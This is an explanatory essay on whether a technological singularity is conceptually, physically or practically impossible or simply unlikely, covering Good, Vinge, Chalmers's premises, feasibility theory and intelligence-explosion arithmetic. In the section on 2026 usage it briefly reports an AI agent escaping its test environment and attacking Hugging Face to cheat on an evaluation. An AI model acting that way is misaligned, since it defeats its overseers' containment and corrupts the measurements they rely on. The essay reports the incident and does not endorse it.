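# Is the technological singularity conceptually impossible, practically impossible, or simply unlikely?

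## What "the singularity" means, and three ways it might never happen

The technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems become good enough at AI research to design systems better than themselves, the new systems do the same, and so on until machines far exceed human intelligence. Philosophers, computer scientists and technologists have argued about the idea since the 1960s. Some expect it soon or think it has already begun. Others doubt it, arguing that the idea makes no sense, that nobody could carry it out, or that it simply won't happen.

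### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument behind the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network of some kind, but he did not try to guess what principles machines would use to design all the later ones.

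Good moves quickly from one machine to a series of them. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out this step in *The Singularity* (2010), the paper that most academic discussion now starts from. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines, provided that each one does what it is capable of doing.

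Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later introduced the name in a 1983 opinion article and brought it into wider use with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years after that. *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as the point at which technology creates minds of greater than human intelligence and "our old models must be discarded". Vinge described four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

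The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's case rests more on trends than on Good's argument. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He also expected people to merge with their machines until no distinction remained between them. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045.

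### Three senses of the word

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "the singularity", and an objection to one meaning may not apply to the others. Chalmers distinguishes three senses.

In the loose sense, a singularity is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Kurzweil's definition fits this sense, as does the oldest recorded use of the word for technological change, a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge considered a different matter. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

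In its core sense, which comes from Good, a singularity is an intelligence explosion in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. This definition leaves open how fast the explosion happens and whether it has an upper limit.

The strict sense takes the word from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers gets there by adding a "speed explosion" to the intelligence explosion, an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that human-level AI designers need two years of work, as they experience time, to produce successors that run twice as fast and are 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years. The second generation works at double speed, so its round takes one year, and the rounds after that take six months, three months and so on. The total is

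2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten rounds, a day or two before the four-year mark, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as the first ones and are about 2.6 times as intelligent. If the pattern never breaks, infinitely many rounds fit inside the four years, and speed and intelligence both grow beyond any finite limit.

Chalmers does not think that this could happen. Finite energy alone would stop the series, and so would relativity and quantum mechanics if physicists have them right. But he sees no reason to suppose that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, and an explosion that stopped at those limits could still leave people far behind. Showing that nothing grows forever therefore rules out a singularity only in the strict sense. Even Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though extreme enough to look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced themselves.

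For the core sense Chalmers needs a way to mark how far the explosion has got, and he defines three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

This definition of "AI" is much more demanding than the everyday one, which covers chess programs and spam filters. The levels also rest on an assumption Chalmers makes to keep the argument simple, that there is such a thing as intelligence and that a single measure can assign a value of it to any system. He does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. For the purposes of the argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. Critics have most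 reason to attack the first assumption, since "AI++" means nothing if minds cannot be ranked by intelligence.

From here on, "singularity" without further comment has the core sense: an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence.

### How people use the word in late 2026

The public uses the term more loosely. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world "had entered the singularity" on 1 January, though they admitted that the term was fuzzy. Their reasons were that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year and that the median new business was earning 50% more than the median business in the previous year's group had earned at the same stage. These figures are evidence of unusually fast change in business, but they have little bearing on whether machines are designing better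 machines.

The heads of AI companies have made similar claims. Elon Musk announced the singularity in January and Sam Altman of OpenAI did so in July, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun. He published the speech in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*) and wrote there that it was inspired by the year's trend of AI starting to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. This trend is closer to the core sense of "singularity" than Stripe's sales figures are, because AI research is itself a science, but it doesn't include the loop in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

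In a post that Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether the news from a few weeks in 2026 would have looked like the beginning of an AI singularity to people twenty years earlier. He answers "yes, absolutely", and adds that the singularity is so far very unevenly distributed. His test is a good guard against changing the criteria after the fact. But it can only establish a beginning, and a process can begin just as Good described and then slow down well short of superintelligence.

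Some of the public disagreement is more about the word than the facts. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts the "gentle" singularity Altman described in 2025, which arrives gradually as each new capability becomes routine, with Kurzweil's version, which involves an unmistakable break. The article was prompted by an incident in July, when an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that this was no singularity because the system had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. The core sense of the term requires neither. An AI system that designed its successor on its developers' instructions, and never disobeyed them, would still fit Good's description.

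Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of six short views, stretches the word further. Under the heading of the singularity, its contributors discuss whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will become conscious. These questions are important, but an intelligence explosion could happen whatever the answers are.

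### Three ways it might never happen

In his 2020 survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller gives three reasons the singularity might never occur. It may be conceptually impossible, it may be practically impossible, or it may just not happen because of contingent events (events that could have gone otherwise), such as "people actively preventing it".

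Müller did not define the three, but they differ greatly. If a singularity is conceptually impossible, its description is contradictory, like "the largest whole number", and no amount of money or discovery could bring it about. If it is practically impossible, the description is coherent, but people and machines cannot achieve it with the means available to them. If it is simply unlikely, they could achieve it, but something such as a war, a loss of interest or a treaty stops them. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to regulate AI research, because there would be nothing to prevent in the first case, whereas in the last the absence of a singularity might depend on the regulation.

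Müller has since revised the entry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text, which he wrote in early 2026, reports a debate about whether a singularity lies on the trajectory of current AI and "whether it is even possible, conceptually or practically". That passage no longer mentions contingent events or prevention. The tone has also changed. In 2020 Müller thought the philosophically interesting question was whether the singularity is just a "myth". The revised text describes the writers who called it a myth as earlier contributors who tried to stop the discussion, and it notes that the discussion has instead moved into the mainstream, with major AI companies now talking about how to avoid human extinction.

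The older wording is more useful. If people succeed in preventing a singularity, it was still conceptually and practically possible, so a question about only those two kinds of impossibility doesn't cover this case.

Few of the people in this debate sort themselves under Müller's headings, but most of them lean towards one answer:

- Good, Vinge and Kurzweil expected a singularity, and Vinge went as far as to write that if it can happen, it will.
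- Chalmers holds that superintelligence will come, probably within centuries, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create it.
- Müller himself raised a conceptual doubt in 2020, when he observed that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every agent has a rank, without discussing it at any length.
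- The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued, on different grounds, that human thought exceeds what any computing machine can do.
- John Searle and Ned Block, also philosophers, argued that even a machine that emulated the whole brain might have no mind or intelligence.
- Luciano Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia are the writers whom Müller associates with the word "myth", the view that actual AI research is not heading towards a singularity at all.
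- The philosopher David Thorstad, in a 2025 paper called *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, doubts that self-improving systems could keep up the growth that the hypothesis needs.

Vinge's remark is the boldest position on the list, because it claims that if the singularity is possible, it will happen. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. If the singularity was impossible, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. People would be left with very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

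## How conceptual impossibility, practical impossibility and improbability differ

Vinge claims that if a singularity can happen, it will, but the claim depends on which of the many uses of "can" is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with ten true sentences about what cannot happen or what people cannot do. Nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature excludes it. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast, and you cannot deduct your holidays from your taxes, because the law doesn't allow it. Someone who denies that there will be a singularity might have any of these kinds of reasons.

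### Four kinds of failure

Müller's phrase "practically impossible" seems to cover both things that the laws of nature exclude and things that are merely out of reach. Different evidence bears on the two, so it helps to separate them, which makes four kinds of failure:

- A largest prime number is conceptually impossible. If there were one, you could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of 1, so it would need a prime factor that is missing from the list. This contradiction would remain whatever the laws of nature were.
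- A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. There is no contradiction in a story about a wheel that powers a factory for ever without fuel, but the wheel would violate the conservation of energy.
- A bridge across the Atlantic by next year is practically impossible. The laws of nature don't exclude it, but nobody could design, pay for and build it in twelve months.
- A new household refrigerator that uses CFCs, the coolants that damage the ozone layer, is an example of contingent non-occurrence: something that could happen in practice but doesn't. Manufacturers made such refrigerators for decades and still know how. They stopped because governments agreed to phase the gases out.

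Banning something does not make it impossible, or even guarantee that it won't happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, morality and the law both forbid murder, but people still commit it.

### Which claims follow from which

If a description contradicts itself, nothing in nature can fit it, so nobody can bring it about and it will never happen. The implications therefore run in one direction:

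conceptually impossible → physically impossible → practically impossible → will not happen

These implications do not hold in reverse. The perpetual motion machine is physically impossible but not contradictory, the bridge is out of reach but breaks no law of nature, and the refrigerator is not sold in shops although any large manufacturer could make it. By these implications, a largest prime is conceptually, physically and practically impossible. To give each case only one label, this report names the deepest obstacle, so "practically impossible" below means that the laws of nature allow something but the agents in question cannot do it.

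The last arrow does not hold for every event. Nobody can bring about a solar eclipse, yet eclipses happen. The arrow holds for a singularity because somebody or something has to build each new machine, but only if no possible builder could do this, including the machines that earlier builders have made.

Possibility passes along the chain in the opposite direction. If engineers could build a device, then the laws of nature allow it and its description is consistent. Each kind of objection therefore takes something different to refute. A description whose definitions are consistent with one another, however fanciful, is enough to refute a claim of conceptual impossibility. Refuting a claim of physical impossibility takes a mechanism that would work under the known laws of nature. Refuting a claim of practical impossibility takes a route that particular people or machines could follow with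 resources they could obtain. Only an actual singularity could refute the prediction that there will never be one.

Finding a practical way to bring about a singularity would also show that it is conceptually and physically possible, while a logically consistent model would establish only conceptual possibility. Slow progress in AI laboratories is therefore no evidence that the idea is contradictory.

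### What reflection alone can show

Conceptual impossibility depends only on logic and meaning, but trying to imagine something is an imperfect test for it, because people can overlook contradictions. Someone who doesn't know the proof that there are infinitely many primes can easily imagine a finite list of all of them. Imagining something is good evidence that it is possible only if the imagined case stays consistent under further reasoning and as details are added. For a singularity, those details include what intelligence is and how to compare the intelligence of very different systems.

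Even careful reasoning also cannot uncover every necessary truth, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, published from lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970. In one of his examples, "Hesperus" is a name for a bright object in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" is a name for one in the morning sky. People had to discover by observation that both are the planet Venus, yet Venus could not have failed to be itself. Similarly, chemists needed experiments to learn that gold has atomic number 79, but on Kripke's view a substance with a different atomic number would not be gold, however closely it resembled it.

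Philosophers disagree about what such examples show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a camp that recognises two kinds of necessity, one about how the world could have been and the other about what evidence and reasoning can rule out. On this view, something can be impossible even if reasoning cannot rule it out. Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson accept only one kind. They hold that if ideal reasoning cannot rule out a complete situation without evidence, the world could have been that way. They explain Kripke's cases by saying that a sentence can describe such a situation in two ways, depending on whether we treat the situation as the actual world or as an alternative to it.

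Suppose scientists discovered that intelligence is by its nature a biological process, just as gold is by its nature element 79. On Kripke's view, an intelligent machine would then be impossible in the strongest sense, even though its description had never seemed contradictory. But the discovery would not stop anyone from building machines that did everything intelligent beings do, including designing better machines. It would only mean that those machines could not correctly be called intelligent. Chalmers avoids this problem by measuring intelligence through behaviour.

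Philosophers also disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different. Necessitarians think they could not, which would make a perpetual motion machine as impossible as gold with 78 protons. They say that anyone who imagines massive bodies disobeying the law of gravitation is imagining a different property, which they call "schmass". Their opponents reply that it is a law that nothing has schmass, so the imagined case still breaks a law. The distinction between the four kinds of failure holds whichever side is right, because both agree that people learn the laws from experience and not from the meanings of words.

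### For whom, by when and with what

A claim that something is practically impossible is incomplete unless it specifies who is trying, how long they have and what they have to work with. The philosopher David Lewis (1976) explains why in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*. He argues that something can happen if it is compatible with the relevant facts, and that context determines which facts are relevant. Given only the facts about their throats and nervous systems, Lewis could speak Finnish and an ape could not. Given the further fact that he had never learned it, Lewis could not speak Finnish either. Both statements about Lewis are true, and a contradiction appears only if someone changes the relevant facts partway through an argument.

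Critics still question Lewis's account of "can", as Garrett and Joaquin (2026) note in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, which marks the fiftieth anniversary of his article. In his contribution to the issue, Brian Garrett objects that logical compatibility is too weak a test, since an ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with a description of its larynx. Lewis's speaking Finnish is also compatible with the fact that Trump is president, but it would be absurd to conclude that, relative to this fact, he can speak it. A useful claim about what someone can do therefore has to hold the laws of nature fixed and account for all the relevant facts, such as training, tools, money and time.

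Political philosophers have developed this idea under the name "feasibility". Silva (2019) observes that hardly anyone had examined what the word meant until *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith 2012) proposed that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith then asked who "we" are. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they rot. A single worker could not finish in time, however hard she tried, but the harvest is feasible if a fruit-pickers' union is nearby. Lawford-Smith concludes that an outcome is feasible if, within the relevant period, some agent has an available action with a nonzero probability of producing it.

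Lawford-Smith distinguishes several "hard constraints" that can rule out an action for an agent. Logic and the laws of nature apply to everyone at all times. A construction firm's budget and workforce are also absolute limits, but only for now. Other constraints apply only to a particular agent, such as a person who speaks only one language. Even these can change: Lawford-Smith could not speak Portuguese, but she could enrol in a class and learn it. Similarly, it may be that no company can build superintelligence with the knowledge and equipment it has today, but that several could acquire what they need over thirty years.

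Because a probability above zero is easy to achieve, Lawford-Smith also defines a version of feasibility that comes in degrees:

feasibility of an outcome = probability of the outcome, given the best action available to any agent.

The formula assumes that the agent chooses that action. Otherwise people could make a demand infeasible by refusing to meet it. Other people's choices are part of the agent's circumstances. For instance, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, but much less feasible for Australia to bring about their immigration. Similarly, an enforced ban on AI research is an external constraint on a company that wants to build superintelligence, but it is a choice for the governments that impose it, because they could reverse it. The ban can therefore make a singularity practically impossible for the company while leaving it possible for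 humanity.

Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, shows that every definition of feasibility has difficulties. Logical or natural possibility is too generous a standard, since the laws of nature allow one person to eradicate poverty. Defining feasibility by cost confuses how expensive a project is with whether it can be done, since a ruinously expensive project may still be achievable. A more promising test is whether the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. By this test, Australia could process refugees on its own territory, even though its government is strongly inclined not to. It could not eliminate recreational drugs.

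The "if it tried" test fits a singularity imperfectly. Competing companies might bring one about together without any of them aiming at it, and Southwood notes that outcomes with no single agent behind them are a problem for existing accounts. His example is democracy in Equatorial Guinea, which might evolve gradually even if no person or group could establish it. The agents behind a singularity also change, because people have to achieve only the early steps, after which the machines do the designing. Evidence about what human engineers can do is therefore not enough to show that the later steps are practically impossible.

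### Blocked capacities and missing ones

A "defeater", in Chalmers's sense, stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because then his claim that superintelligence will come in the absence of defeaters would be almost trivially true. He explains in a footnote that someone with a capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. A defeater can therefore be a lack of motivation or an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster.

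In the same footnote, Chalmers concedes that there is a "blurry line" between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances that mean it was never there. He gives limited resources as a case that could fall on either side. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for the difference between practical impossibility and contingent non-occurrence. Suppose AI systems in 2040 know how to design better successors but need more electricity to train them than the grid can supply. It is natural to say that the shortage has blocked a real capacity if a war has just destroyed half the power stations, but more natural to say that the capacity was missing if no country could have built enough power stations by then.

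Claims of practical impossibility are much less vague when they specify the agent, the date and the resources. Training the successors could be practically impossible for one company by 2040 on the existing grid, but possible for a large country by 2060. Notes on ability that Lewis left at his death suggest a further test. According to a summary that Garrett quotes, people are able to do something if there is no obstacle, and an obstacle has to be robust enough that it "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". An electricity shortage caused by one cold winter would not count as an obstacle, but one that took decades of construction to fix would. Since robustness is a matter of degree, some cases will stay unclear. Garrett objects that the account does not explain why nobody can sit and stand at the same time, since there is no obstacle to doing so. It is impossible because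 the description is contradictory, which no list of obstacles would capture.

It is not always clear whether a lack of motivation makes an action practically impossible. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, but he is incapable of trying. Many people would say that he cannot perform the rescue, although some philosophers disagree.

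### "It will not happen" and "it is unlikely"

How likely an event is and whether it happens are separate matters. A storm may be very likely to flood a city until engineers close the flood barrier, and a lottery winner had only a tiny chance of winning. "Simply unlikely" is therefore a poor description of the contingent kind of failure, though people often use it that way. A person might give a singularity a low probability because they suspect a contradiction, a physical limit, a shortage of resources or a future ban, so improbability is not a fifth kind of failure.

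Anyone estimating the probability also needs to say whether the estimate takes prevention into account. Someone may think a singularity is 80% likely if nobody intervenes but only 20% likely overall, because they expect governments to intervene. These two numbers are consistent, and Chalmers's argument concerns only the first. If governments did prevent a singularity, that would not show that 80% had been too high.

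A very low probability does not establish practical impossibility either. Southwood notes that it is virtually certain that Australia will not invade Tuvalu, yet an invasion is feasible. Lewis accuses fatalists of treating "won't" as if it meant "can't". His imagined fatalist argues that Lewis cannot vote Republican next autumn because it was already true in 1548 that he would not. Lewis replies that this is really a fact about the future, disguised as one about the past, and that such facts have no bearing on what he is able to do. Garrett gives the example of a garden gate that stood open all day on 1 May 1921. A man who strolled past could have closed it, even though nobody did. Likewise, if historians in 2200 found that there had never been a singularity, they would need some further reason to call it impossible.

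### The three senses of "singularity"

The strict sense shows the difference between conceptual and physical impossibility especially well. In Chalmers's series of design rounds, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as the first ones after *n* rounds, when 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. If *t* is the number of years that have passed at the end of a round, then

speed = 4 ÷ (4 − *t*).

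This gives a speed of 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half. Every machine in the model has a finite speed, but the speeds rise without limit as *t* approaches 4, because the endless sequence of rounds fits inside four years. The model is consistent, so a strict singularity is not conceptually impossible.

The series is physically impossible, however. The thirtieth round would last about 0.12 seconds, too short for light to travel once around the Earth. By the sixtieth round, light could travel only about three centimetres in the time taken to design and build the machine. Long before the series ended, the designers would have no time to move the parts or even send one another a signal.

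A singularity in the loose sense is much harder to rule out on principle. The core sense is the only one of the three for which all four kinds of failure are still seriously disputed.

| Sense | Conceptual | Physical | Practical | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: ever faster technological change | No failure: the description is consistent | A failure only if the acceleration has to continue for ever | Fails if money, labour or materials run short | Fails if war, depression or regulation slows research |
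| Core: an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence | Fails if no measure can rank very different minds by intelligence | Fails if the laws of nature set a ceiling too close to human level | Fails if each improvement demands more than people and machines can supply | Fails if people decide against it or a disaster stops them |
| Strict: speed and intelligence grow beyond every finite limit | No failure: the four-year series is consistent | Fails: the rounds become too short for any physical process | Out of reach for every agent, because it is physically impossible | Nothing for people to prevent |

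## The argument that a singularity will come unless something stops it

The most careful case for a singularity in the core sense is the one that Chalmers set out in 2010. He broke Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject. There are three:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, then within decades there will be AI+, which exceeds every human (the extension premise).
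3. If there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, or superintelligence (the amplification premise).

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence within centuries. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion, so he is claiming only what will happen if intelligent systems, human or artificial, use the capacities they have.

Chalmers deliberately set generous time limits. He distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from computer hardware, because he thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He considered "within years" a reasonable guess for the two later steps, but his argument requires only that they happen within decades.

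### Reaching human level

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with the emulation argument. He argues that the human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, a successful emulation would count as AI.

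Biology supports the first step, because every other organ seems to be a machine of this kind. The second assumes that people can simulate physical processes as closely as they like, given enough time to develop the technology. Chalmers doesn't require the emulation to be an ordinary computer program. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that something non-physical, which nobody could reproduce, helps to steer the brain. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

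Chalmers also gives an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who considers the question will live on such a planet. Evolution's success here may therefore be little evidence of how hard the task is. Some evidence avoids this problem, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. But in his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers treated the evolutionary argument as secondary and relied mostly on the emulation argument.

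In the same reply he gave a rough timetable for emulation. He thought scientists should be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and large-scale organisation, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. On these estimates, which he admitted were "seat-of-the-pants", the emulation argument depends heavily on having centuries to work with.

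### Going beyond human level

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, AI+ follows almost by definition.

Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Human reproduction creates it, but improving the process would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since making an already accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore gives the first premise its best support but gives the second no direct support. Chalmers suggests that people could still find an extendible method by running emulated brains on faster hardware, putting them to work in large groups or modifying them.

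Developers can extend a machine learning system directly, by improving its learning algorithm or training it for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built with machine learning, so the extension premise is easier to defend than it would be if emulation were the only way forward. An opponent could still argue that human intelligence happens to be at the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can build. Chalmers cannot rule this out, but he finds it implausible that evolution has just reached the maximum.

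### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's intelligence explosion, and Chalmers supports it with an argument by mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, whether the creator is a person or a machine. Let δ be the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument then runs:

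1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series continues without end, it reaches AI++.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 holds if δ is a ratio, such as 10%, and superintelligence means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

The argument then depends entirely on step 2, which requires that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can also design a significantly better system than its creator could. This assumes that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called much the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

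Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the thesis. If human intelligence is 1 and every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, generation *n* has an intelligence of 1.1ⁿ. A hundredfold rise then takes

log 100 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

so the 49th generation is the first to pass the mark. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. The result is

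1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

Every machine in this series is better than its creator, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. The table also shows two other patterns.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Generations for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles: 10%, 20%, 40%, … | About 5 million | 7 |
| Stays at 10% | 2.6 | 49 |
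| 10% divided by the generation's number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 1.21 | Never gets there |

In the third pattern, intelligence has no upper limit, but a hundredfold rise would take about two trillion years even at one generation per second. So a critic of the amplification premise only needs to show that the gains shrink fast enough, even if intelligence has no limit.

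It is also enough for a proponent if the thesis holds for one type of machine that people can build, and for the number of generations that superintelligence requires, which is 49 in the steady case.

To fit 49 generations into thirty years, each would also have to take a little over seven months on average. Chalmers expects the later rounds to be quick because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving its initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making technology takes decades. The study also proves that growth through separate rounds of improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough. This is another obstacle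 to a singularity in the strict sense, but a singularity in the core sense needs only a finite number of rounds.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by pointing out that small differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, for example, and an average person would not have. Chalmers also suspects that a 10% gain in intelligence would bring breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%, as in the top row of the table. But the computer Turing helped to invent was not a better designer than he was, and his example covers only one step, while the thesis requires the effect to persist through dozens.

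The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, there is almost certainly another, such as the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially if the measure is their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers responds by accepting only measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough. That keeps the conclusion interesting, but the argument still relies on a thesis about percentages, and nobody has specified the scale on which to calculate them.

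Chalmers's 2012 reply includes a parody of Good's argument. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley had asked him to imagine a "superteacher", someone whom we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that people may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, especially as they approach the limits of the human brain. A defender of the singularity can reply that machines that design other machines face no such fixed limit. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion will happen. The argument also depends on claims about how design ability grows, which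 Thorstad disputes.

### The obstacles Chalmers sees

Chalmers sorts the ways his argument could fail into three kinds of obstacle, and he thinks that no knockdown argument excludes any of them.

Structural obstacles would mean that no ability amplifies itself. Humans might be close to the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or they might start a series of improved systems in which each gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of these obstacles. He also discusses whether designers who improve a system in small steps might get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though much better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely, because a mind can be changed in so many ways and because a designer can go straight to a very different design that looks promising.

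A correlation obstacle would arise if few other abilities improved along with the one that grows explosively. Machines might, for instance, become ever better programmers without getting better at science or at settling wars. Chalmers considers it an open question how far abilities are correlated, but he expects enough correlation to make an explosion interesting. He adds that a machine that lacks an ability might still be able to build others that have it. Framing the problem this way also lets him restate the argument in terms of particular abilities, without a general notion of intelligence.

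Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, can be situational, like a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, as when people or AI+ systems decide against creating successors. Most feedback loops in nature stop when some resource runs out, and Chalmers accepts that this one could too, although he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+. He considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind of obstacle, and motivational defeaters the most likely to prevent a singularity.

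### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom asks how fast the explosion would be in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His formula, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* presents it, is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As the guide notes, the formula is true by definition, so a prediction has to come from claims about the two quantities.

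Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low, or even to fall, around human level. He gives several reasons:

- A project could buy more computers and run more copies of its system, or run them faster.
- A system that had just learned to read well could absorb the contents of the internet and gain centuries of human knowledge in a short time.
- One missing insight might hold AI back until everything else was in place, so that finding it would carry a system well past human level at once.
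- If the first AI was an emulated brain, the hard work of scanning the brain would be over, and programmers could improve the result by experimenting with software.

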